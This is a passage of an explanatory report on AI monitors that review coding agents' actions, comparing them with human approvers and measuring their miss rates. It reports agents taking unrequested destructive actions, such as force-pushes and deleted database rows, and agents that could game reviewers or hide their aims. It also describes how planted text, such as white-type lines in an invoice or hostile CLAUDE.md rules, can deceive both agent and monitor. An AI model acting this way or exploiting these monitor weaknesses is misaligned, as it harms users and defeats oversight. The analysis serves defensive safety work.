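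*Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which auto mode did far better. Apollo, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks and other failures into records of real coding sessions and recommended improvements. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it made changes. The 7% figure includes attacks Apollo had already shown Anthropic, but Apollo withheld others for the retest. Of the withheld attacks, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

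Difficult tests of the same product have produced miss rates of 7% and 70%. The tests used different versions of the product and different harmful actions, and a miss rate means little without knowing what those actions were. Uploading passwords to a stranger's server looks wrong to almost any reviewer, but deleting a colleague's files may look exactly like deleting the user's own.

### What users do with permission prompts

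In daily use, the alternative to an AI monitor is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. It sees a rate this high as a sign that many users click by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention; we also need to know which requests they refuse. In the worked example, only 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in its test, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

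Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is better evidence, since it shows that the same users do object when they are reading. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so a rejected plan may have been safe.

Users' accounts support the idea of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, and some skipped the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust.

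Many users have also stopped seeing the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that turns off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic says experienced users do this roughly twice as often, though they also interrupt the agent more while it works. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching the work, which helps only if they notice a problem before it does damage.

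*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often a user's refusal prevents harm.

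### The study of 1,053 testers

The most direct comparison between people and a monitor is a study that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

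Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

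| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers would have done little to make up for auto mode's mistakes. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester for every command would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. Willison, an independent commentator, points out that auto mode alone would still have failed to stop 11% of the commands.

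The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start.

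Some features of the study probably made the testers do worse than users at home would. They had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have helped them. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

The planted commands may also have favored auto mode, because they replaced the text of a prompt instead of arising from the agent's own attempt to finish the job. A clearly dangerous command with no connection to the task should be easier for a monitor to catch than an overeager action that almost fits the user's request. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, 1,053 trials would give a precise estimate for those commands but a much less certain one for dangerous commands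 in general. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either side in this study, although auto mode's low rate on ordinary traffic makes it unlikely that it did better by blocking everything.

Even with these reservations, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to put down to chance. The study is good evidence of how well a lone user catches harmful actions when she is busy with something else and nobody has told her to look for danger. But the testers were approving their own agent's work, like the designer with her invoice. They weren't appointed as independent reviewers, had no evidence from outside the session and weren't answerable for what they approved. The study therefore can't show how auto mode compares with a careful second person.

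### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live service's database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

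Unlike the testers' sessions, these sessions involve real projects and real consequences. But users chose their own mode. People who work on production databases may prefer to approve commands themselves, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm regardless of who reviewed the commands.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions. At the reported rates, about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and 7 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. These counts are invented, and the real ones may favour auto mode, but Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to check.

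### What a careful second person might catch

People do better when they know they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of the commands that went beyond the task, such as by opening a file of passwords.

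The players also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A monitor with a false-block rate of 0.4% blocks far fewer safe commands, although the game included safe commands that look suspicious and most real commands don't.

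The threat players missed most often was a command called "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved even though the log just above the prompt showed that the command would send data to an outside server. Many players evidently hadn't read or understood the log.

The game comes closest to testing people who have been told to look for threats, but its conditions differ a good deal from a second approver's work. About 34% of the commands were threats, so players had good reason to be suspicious throughout. A colleague reviewing the 10,000 actions in the worked example would meet one harmful action in every 500 and might well stop expecting any. scalex.dev also warns that this was a game under artificial time pressure, not an academic study. The nurses in the randomised trial of double-checking, who were trained and knew that checking was their job, caught a similar share of planted errors when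 they checked alone (66.3%). The tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much, but both results are far above 13.6%.

More expertise may not close the gap. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, only 2.7% recognised that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and experts in the relevant field were more easily deceived than others. Those participants were using an agent, not reviewing permission prompts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A second person who made the same generic checks would miss the defect too.

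*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a design closer to the missing comparison. Its participants went through a simulated day with an assistant that took 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging travel. One group allowed or denied each action, another let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third set standing rules in advance. These everyday tasks are closer to the designer's work than programming is. But participants supervised their own assistants, so none was a second approver.

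None of these studies gives the same realistic actions to a monitor and to a colleague whose job is to review them. In a fair test, the colleague could open the relevant files or phone the supplier, and researchers would count false blocks as well as misses for both. If 20 actions in 10,000 are harmful, as in the worked example, researchers would need about 100,000 actions to include 200 harmful ones, and one person spending ten seconds on each would take nearly 280 hours to review them. Researchers could save time by including a higher proportion of harmful actions, but the reviewer would then be on the alert, like the players of the game.

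## When will the monitor repeat the agent's mistake?

A monitor that is right 95% of the time will still be a poor second approver if the other 5% are mostly cases the agent also gets wrong. Correlated errors may already weaken double checks by nurses, and they could be a bigger problem for AI systems, because the same company usually builds both the agent and its monitor and sometimes uses the same model for both.

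### How shared mistakes raise the miss rate

Suppose that a share p of the agent's proposed actions should not go ahead, and that the monitor gives the wrong verdict on a share q of all actions. The share on which both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the agent's errors and the monitor's. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same actions. The term pq is the overlap expected by chance, and the second term is the extra overlap. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, in which r is the covariance, P(both wrong) − pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)).

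Let p be 2% and q be 5%. If r is 0, both are wrong on 0.1% of actions. If r is 0.3, the square root comes to about 0.0305, the second term adds 0.9 percentage points, and both are wrong on about 1% of actions. Over 10,000 actions, the difference looks like this:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrong, monitor blocks | 190 | 98 |
| Agent wrong, monitor approves | 10 | 102 |
| Agent right, monitor blocks | 490 | 398 |
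| Agent right, monitor approves | 9,310 | 9,402 |

The monitor gives 500 wrong verdicts in both columns, so its overall accuracy is the same, but it misses 5% of the agent's errors in the first column and about 51% in the second. At these error rates, r cannot go above about 0.62, where the monitor would miss all 200 of the agent's errors.

r can be positive even when the two systems don't share a misunderstanding. If a provider tunes its monitor to avoid false blocks, the monitor will be wrong more often about harmful actions than about acceptable ones, whichever agent proposes them. To isolate shared mistakes, a tester would have to compare how often the monitor misses its own agent's errors with how often it misses equally difficult errors from another source.

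Few published tests allow this comparison, and a miss rate measured on another system's errors can be far too low. If a provider tested the monitor in the example on unrelated errors, it would report a miss rate of 5%, but the rate for its customers would be 51%. Anthropic planted the dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 testers, and OpenAI tested its reviewer on synthetic cases, so the companies' own agents would not necessarily have mistaken these actions for acceptable ones. Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions is small, but it is better in this respect because agents actually attempted them.

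### When the monitor misreads consent

Those 52 actions also provide the clearest example of a monitor making the same mistake as an agent. The classifier usually recognised the danger in the actions it missed but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history with a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action too.

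An overeager agent often goes too far because it reads a request too broadly, and a monitor that reads the request just as broadly will find nothing wrong. If the designer told her agent to "deal with the printer's invoice", the agent might pay it, and the monitor would see an instruction about the invoice followed by a payment to the printer. She may have wanted the agent to query a charge, and a colleague who was unsure could ask her.

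Vague instructions can mislead any reader, so this doesn't prove that the agent and monitor share a blind spot. Anthropic doesn't report how a person or another company's model would have judged the same 52 actions. But its experiments with the classifier's input suggest that the problem lies in interpreting the user's words. A version that read only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A version that also read the agent's remarks and the results of its tool calls did worse on the overeager actions than the version Anthropic chose. Anthropic thinks this is partly because the agent's framing influenced the verdict.

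The classifier therefore has to read the user's messages and risk misreading them. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Another option is to change which model does the reviewing, with three degrees of separation from the agent to consider.

### A fresh call to the same model

The smallest step is to send the action to the same model in a new conversation. Claude Code usually does this when its normal reviewing model is unavailable.

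Reviewing an action in a new conversation mostly removes a model's tendency to go easy on its own work, which Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They tested ten models on tasks such as writing code and handling email, presenting the same action either as the model's own earlier output or as material a user had submitted in a new conversation. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

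The bias also made it harder to tell good work from bad. When GPT-5 judged its own code in a new conversation, it scored 0.99 on a measure of how reliably a judge rates working code above broken code, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.89 when it wrote and judged the code in the same response. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings, so the effect seems to come from the structure of the conversation. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably help.

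Khullar and colleagues also show how a developer could overlook the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's code even in the format that reduced GPT-5's own score to 0.89. Anyone who tested that format only on another model's code would conclude it worked well. The tasks were short and simple, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a long working session.

A separate call also lets the provider give the reviewer a different job. Trębacz and colleagues argue that OpenAI optimises the agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has no task to complete and only decides whether an action should cross the boundary. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors in which an agent takes a forbidden shortcut because it is the quickest way to finish. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer misunderstandings, since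 a reviewer under no pressure can still misread "clean up the PR". Trębacz and colleagues support their argument about pressure with reasoning, and report no test in which the agent reviews its own requests.

Direct tests of fresh reviews have had mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. A fresh review, in a new conversation, scored 28.6% on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. In the original conversation, a single review scored 27.1%, which is not clearly different, and a second review scored 21.7%. Song had claimed a clear advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after failing to verify the records of one run. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't measure how often a fresh review repeats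 the model's own mistakes.

Starting afresh can also deprive the reviewer of information it needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 software designs and asked fresh sessions of Anthropic's Opus model to find them. In one design, a developer had asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. Reviewers that received the conversation with the developer caught 98.3% of such violations, and those that received only the document caught 0.2%, partly because Farrag selected violations that a reader of the document alone would miss. The conversation made little difference to how many defects visible in the document reviewers caught, which was 87.5% with it and 88.4% without it. These results support letting a separate reviewer read what the user said, as both auto mode and Auto-review do.

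Even with the right information, a fresh call to the same model has the same gaps in knowledge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs and judge whether each program would pass a series of tests, then checked the judgments by running the tests. Eight of the 12 judges wrongly passed their own failed work clearly more often than that of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.78 times as often, and GPT-5 about 20 times as often.

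GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two small rates and needs careful interpretation. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and to zero in the easiest. The effect is still large, but it may not be favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and later pass it for the same reason. Either way, the monitor approves the agent's mistake, so the harm to a lone user is the same.

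### A different model from the same provider

In auto mode, Claude Sonnet 5 reviews actions even when the user has chosen a different Claude model as the agent, so the monitor and the agent are normally different models. This should keep the monitor from repeating mistakes that are peculiar to the agent's model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a rough measure of the gain, from tests in which AI judges picked the better of two answers. Two small judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models.

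Models from the same provider still have much in common. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were lenient towards other models in their family as well as towards their own work. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle child safety, comes closer to the decisions that monitors make. It reports that judges were modestly less likely to reject answers from their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave poor answers.

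*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It compared 349 models on one collection of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. On the second collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. After adjusting for accuracy, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher on the first collection and about 2 points higher on the second when both models came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

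The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a monitor that can only approve or block has just one wrong answer available, so the 60% is not a value of r. Kim and colleagues also had some of the models mark the others' answers, which is closer to monitoring. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too.

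Other studies differ on how common leniency is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than the rest of the panel did. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own text over that of other models. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign that GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own answers when grading against a detailed rubric. That study tested only one model from each company, so it can't rule out the bias in general.

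Written criteria, such as auto mode's block rules, may therefore help, but they don't fully solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues found leniency even where each criterion was a test that a program either passes or fails. Because results vary so much, a provider would need to measure leniency for the particular agent and monitor it sells together.

### A model from another provider

Each of the three deployed monitors normally comes from the same company as the agent it reviews. Wu and colleagues showed that the companies can differ when they ran Anthropic's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer. Changing the monitor's provider should remove shared mistakes that come from one company's training methods or its view of what users want, but the evidence suggests that many others remain.

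Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If each answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than expected by chance. For equally accurate models that give plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA equals r. For questions with more options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for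 the probability each model gave each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. Better models might simply be more similar to a good judge, but the partial correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The bias also extended to similar models from other families, so a monitor from a different company could still have it.

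They also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. The tests were multiple-choice, and the results don't show what causes the association.

The pattern that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found also holds in newer models. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). By the joint-error formula, when one model was wrong, a given other model was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, the average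 correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so choosing another provider did not make errors measurably more independent on this test.

Some of this correlation may come from the test itself. If a few reference answers are wrong, accurate models will appear to make the same mistakes on them. The correlation was also between judges comparing answers, not between an agent and a monitor approving its actions. Putting 0.56 into the earlier example therefore wouldn't show that the monitor misses 90% of the agent's errors.

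Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found substantial correlation between models' errors on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, and all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the average error correlation. This gives about 2.2 independent votes for the nine models, and would give about 1.4 for two approvers with the same correlation. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

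A monitor from another company may not use a very different model. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Monitors can also fail together, whoever builds them, because they rely on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) studies this problem in payment approval.

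Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07 on average, when they paired one of the six leading models with a small, freely available one. But the small models chose the better answer only about 66% of the time. In the earlier example, a monitor with a correlation of 0.07 and an error rate of 20% would miss about 40% of the agent's errors, compared with 51% for the more accurate monitor. The less accurate monitor would also block about 20% of acceptable actions, which few users would tolerate.

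A stronger monitor could make fewer errors overall but miss more of the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models are better both at recognising risk and at working out what the user wanted, which is a reason to use the best model available. But suppose, as an invented example, that a better model lowers the monitor's error rate from 5% to 3% and, because it resembles the agent more closely, raises r from 0.3 to 0.5. The monitor would then miss about 63% of the agent's errors instead of 51%. A provider should therefore test a new monitor on the mistakes of the agent it will review.

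Human colleagues share mistakes too. If the nurses in the randomised trial were as careful in pairs as they were alone, the joint-error formula gives a correlation of about 0.49 between their misses, which is similar to the figures for leading AI models. The true correlation may have been lower, since some nurses seem to have tried less hard in pairs. Kohli's results are more favourable to people. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions, while the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so the majority could never be counted as wrong.

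## Can one planted text deceive both the agent and the monitor?

The shared mistakes described so far happen by accident, but an attacker can also try to cause one. The attacker plants text that leads the agent to propose a harmful action, and hopes the monitor will let the action through. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that planted text led both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review, in their default configurations, to run an attacker's code. The agents ran on models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, that now have successors.

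An attack that uses planted text can get past a monitor in two ways. The text may reach the monitor and influence its verdict, or it may lead the agent to take an action that looks acceptable to a monitor that never saw the text. Defending against the first kind of attack can make the second easier.

### How hostile text reaches a monitor

The most direct way to deceive both is to plant text in material the agent reads, such as web pages, emails and files. In the invoice example, the invoice contains a false statement, in white type, that the designer has already confirmed the new account. The agent reads it when it opens the invoice. If the monitor reads the invoice too, it gets a false answer to the question it has to decide.

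Attackers already plant text to mislead AI reviewers. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes programs, found on the company's network in March 2026, that contained such text aimed at its automated security checks. Cloudflare then added similar text to 100 programs it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. One model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, and in the conditions most favorable to attackers, the rate across all the models fell to 53%. The effect varied considerably, and Cloudflare's first results had suggested that the tactic mostly backfired. The models judged programs rather than an agent's actions, and they had no user request to compare the programs with.

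Hostile text can also reach the monitor through the agent's own explanation. A hijacked agent may present a false claim from a web page as its own finding, so the monitor gets the claim from a usually reliable source.

Project instruction files offer a third route. Claude Code's classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md file as the agent, so a rule such as "never force push" steers both, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. An attacker's rule in that file could do the same. The classifier ignores permission lists stored in a project's folder, but a downloaded project can still include a CLAUDE.md file.

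Planted text can deceive the agent, at least. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Forever found a hostile instruction file for Codex on a customer's computer. In Forever's tests, Codex obeyed the file in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code obeyed a different file, which the researchers wrote, about half the time. These figures measure how often the agents obeyed and are not miss rates for auto mode or Auto-review.

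An attacker gains most by getting text into a message that seems to come from the user, because the monitor treats the user's words as authorisation. As described earlier, one Claude agent's instructions to another appear in such a message. The designer can also create the problem herself by pasting the printer's email into the chat. The thief's words then become part of her message, and the monitor has to work out which sentences are hers.

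OpenAI protects one kind of user message from imitation. According to its documentation, when a user approves an action that Auto-review has denied, Codex records the approval in a special marker that applies only to that action. A fake approval planted in a file doesn't carry the marker.

### Persuasion by the agent

An agent can also mislead the monitor with a persuasive argument when no attacker is involved. An overeager agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. A filter that looks for planted instructions is unlikely to flag this, because it is an ordinary but false explanation. This is why Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the monitor, as well as the material the agent has read.

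The classifier did worse at detecting overeager actions when it received both kinds of text. Anthropic suggests that the length of the record may matter as well as the agent's framing, since a shorter record is easier to read. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the drop, and because it added both kinds of text together, we can't tell which kind caused the drop. The test used overeager actions, not attacks, so it supports withholding text even when nobody hostile is involved, but it doesn't measure protection against prompt injection.

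OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's visible remarks. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and that stopping a run after repeated denials makes such attempts less likely to succeed. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against an agent that strategically hides its aims. Such an agent, they write, could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

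Withholding the agent's prose doesn't solve that problem either. Anthropic's classifier can stop a concealed plan if one of the plan's actions breaks a rule. If every action looks innocent and only the agent's reasoning reveals the plan, only a system that reads the reasoning could catch it.

### What withholding text gains and costs

The three deployed monitors differ most in how much of this material they read.

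| Monitor | From the user | Agent's remarks | Material the agent has read | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Messages and CLAUDE.md | No | No | The command itself |
| Chrome's critic | Stated goal | No | No | A description of the action |
| Auto-review | Messages | Visible remarks | Relevant results | The exact request |

The row for auto mode may not hold when Anthropic's server makes the check.

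Withholding the planted text from the classifier works well when an action is suspicious whatever prompted it. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier can recognize this as suspicious without reading the file, because sending passwords to a stranger conflicts with almost anything the user might have asked for. Since the classifier never reads the file, the attacker can't use it to justify the action.

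The protection isn't complete. Chrome's planner chooses each action after reading the page, so a hostile page can still influence the description that the critic receives. In Claude Code, the agent also writes the commands that the classifier reads, though Anthropic removes the attached descriptions and keeps only the part that will run.

A monitor that isn't shown what the agent read can't check where a detail came from. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks to cancel a job without naming it. If the agent then cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic says it accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to injection. The same limitation may help explain why auto mode did so badly in the tests by Ji and colleagues, where the user's own items sat beside similar ones belonging to other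 people.

A monitor that works like auto mode or Chrome's critic would see the designer's agent paying her usual printer a plausible amount. The monitor wouldn't read the false line in white type, but the thief wouldn't need to deceive it, because it couldn't tell whether the account number came from her own records or from the altered invoice.

A monitor like Auto-review could read the invoice. If the agent had also opened last month's invoice, the monitor could detect that the account had changed. It might identify the white text as an attack, or it might accept the text as true.

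Anthropic partly avoids this choice by having Claude Code give the classifier a few facts that Claude Code has checked itself, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic says adding this kind of context was the main change it made between Apollo Research's first attacks and the retest, which had a lower miss rate. That suggests missing evidence had caused some of the misses. But Anthropic has to decide in advance which facts to supply, and those it has described so far are about code, not suppliers' bank accounts.

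### A separate screen for incoming text

If the monitor doesn't read hostile text, something else has to look for it. Anthropic uses a second system, which it calls a probe, to scan files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. When the probe detects a likely injection, it adds a warning for the agent to treat the material as suspect and return to the user's request. The hostile text stays in place, so the agent could still obey it.

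Chrome also checks every page for injections while its agent is working. Parker says this check can prevent actions based on a page the system judges to be deliberately misleading the agent, but he acknowledges that it can't flag everything.

The screen and the monitor complement each other because they look at different things. The screen judges the text without knowing what the agent will do, and the monitor judges the action without reading the text. For an attack to succeed, three things must happen in turn:

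P(success) = P(text evades the screen) × P(agent obeys, if it does) × P(monitor approves, if the agent obeys)

Suppose 5% of planted texts get past the screen and hijack the agent, and the monitor approves 10% of harmful actions in general. If it also approved 10% of the actions these texts cause, 0.5% of attacks would succeed. But when a text looks ordinary enough to pass the screen, the action it causes may look ordinary too. If the monitor approved half of these actions, 2.5% of attacks would succeed.

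In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without the protections and never with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode turns on both layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the monitor contributed. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, which The Decoder also reports, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts.

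### The Trajectory Labs test

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, ran the best-known comparison of auto mode and Auto-review under attack. It tested 72 scenarios in which hostile text tried to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud, and it withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It ran each scenario 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts per model.

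No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded, or 42 of 720. Trajectory also ran the agents without these protections:

| Agent | Attacks succeeding without a monitor | Attacks succeeding with the provider's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

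The 0.09% in the left column is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three Claude models. The agents had already ignored nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The test is strong evidence that these models resist the attacks that Trajectory used, but we can learn little from the zero about how well the classifier would perform once an agent had been hijacked.

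The results for Codex are more informative on that point. About 137 attacks succeeded without protection and 42 with Auto-review, so roughly 3 in 10 of the attacks that could deceive the agent still succeeded with the monitor on. The reviewer may not have approved all 42, because it reviews only actions that need approval and some of the harmful ones may never have reached it. Auto-review also runs alongside a sandbox, which the unprotected mode lacks, so the sandbox may explain part of the drop.

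Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. Ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios. If each attempt were a separate attack, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. If we count each scenario only once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

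Trajectory developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. Every tested model therefore faced attacks designed for a different model, which are easier to resist than attacks from someone who has studied the product in use. Attacks tuned on one Claude model may transfer better to other Claude models, which would have worsened Claude's results. But Anthropic may also have trained the newer models to resist the older one's weaknesses, which would have improved those results.

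The test also used a browser connection that Trajectory built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying models more than the full protection a customer might have. It also acknowledges that the results could change with the newer version of Auto-review, which was released the week before Anthropic published them. Willison welcomed the findings but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a normal step in project setup.

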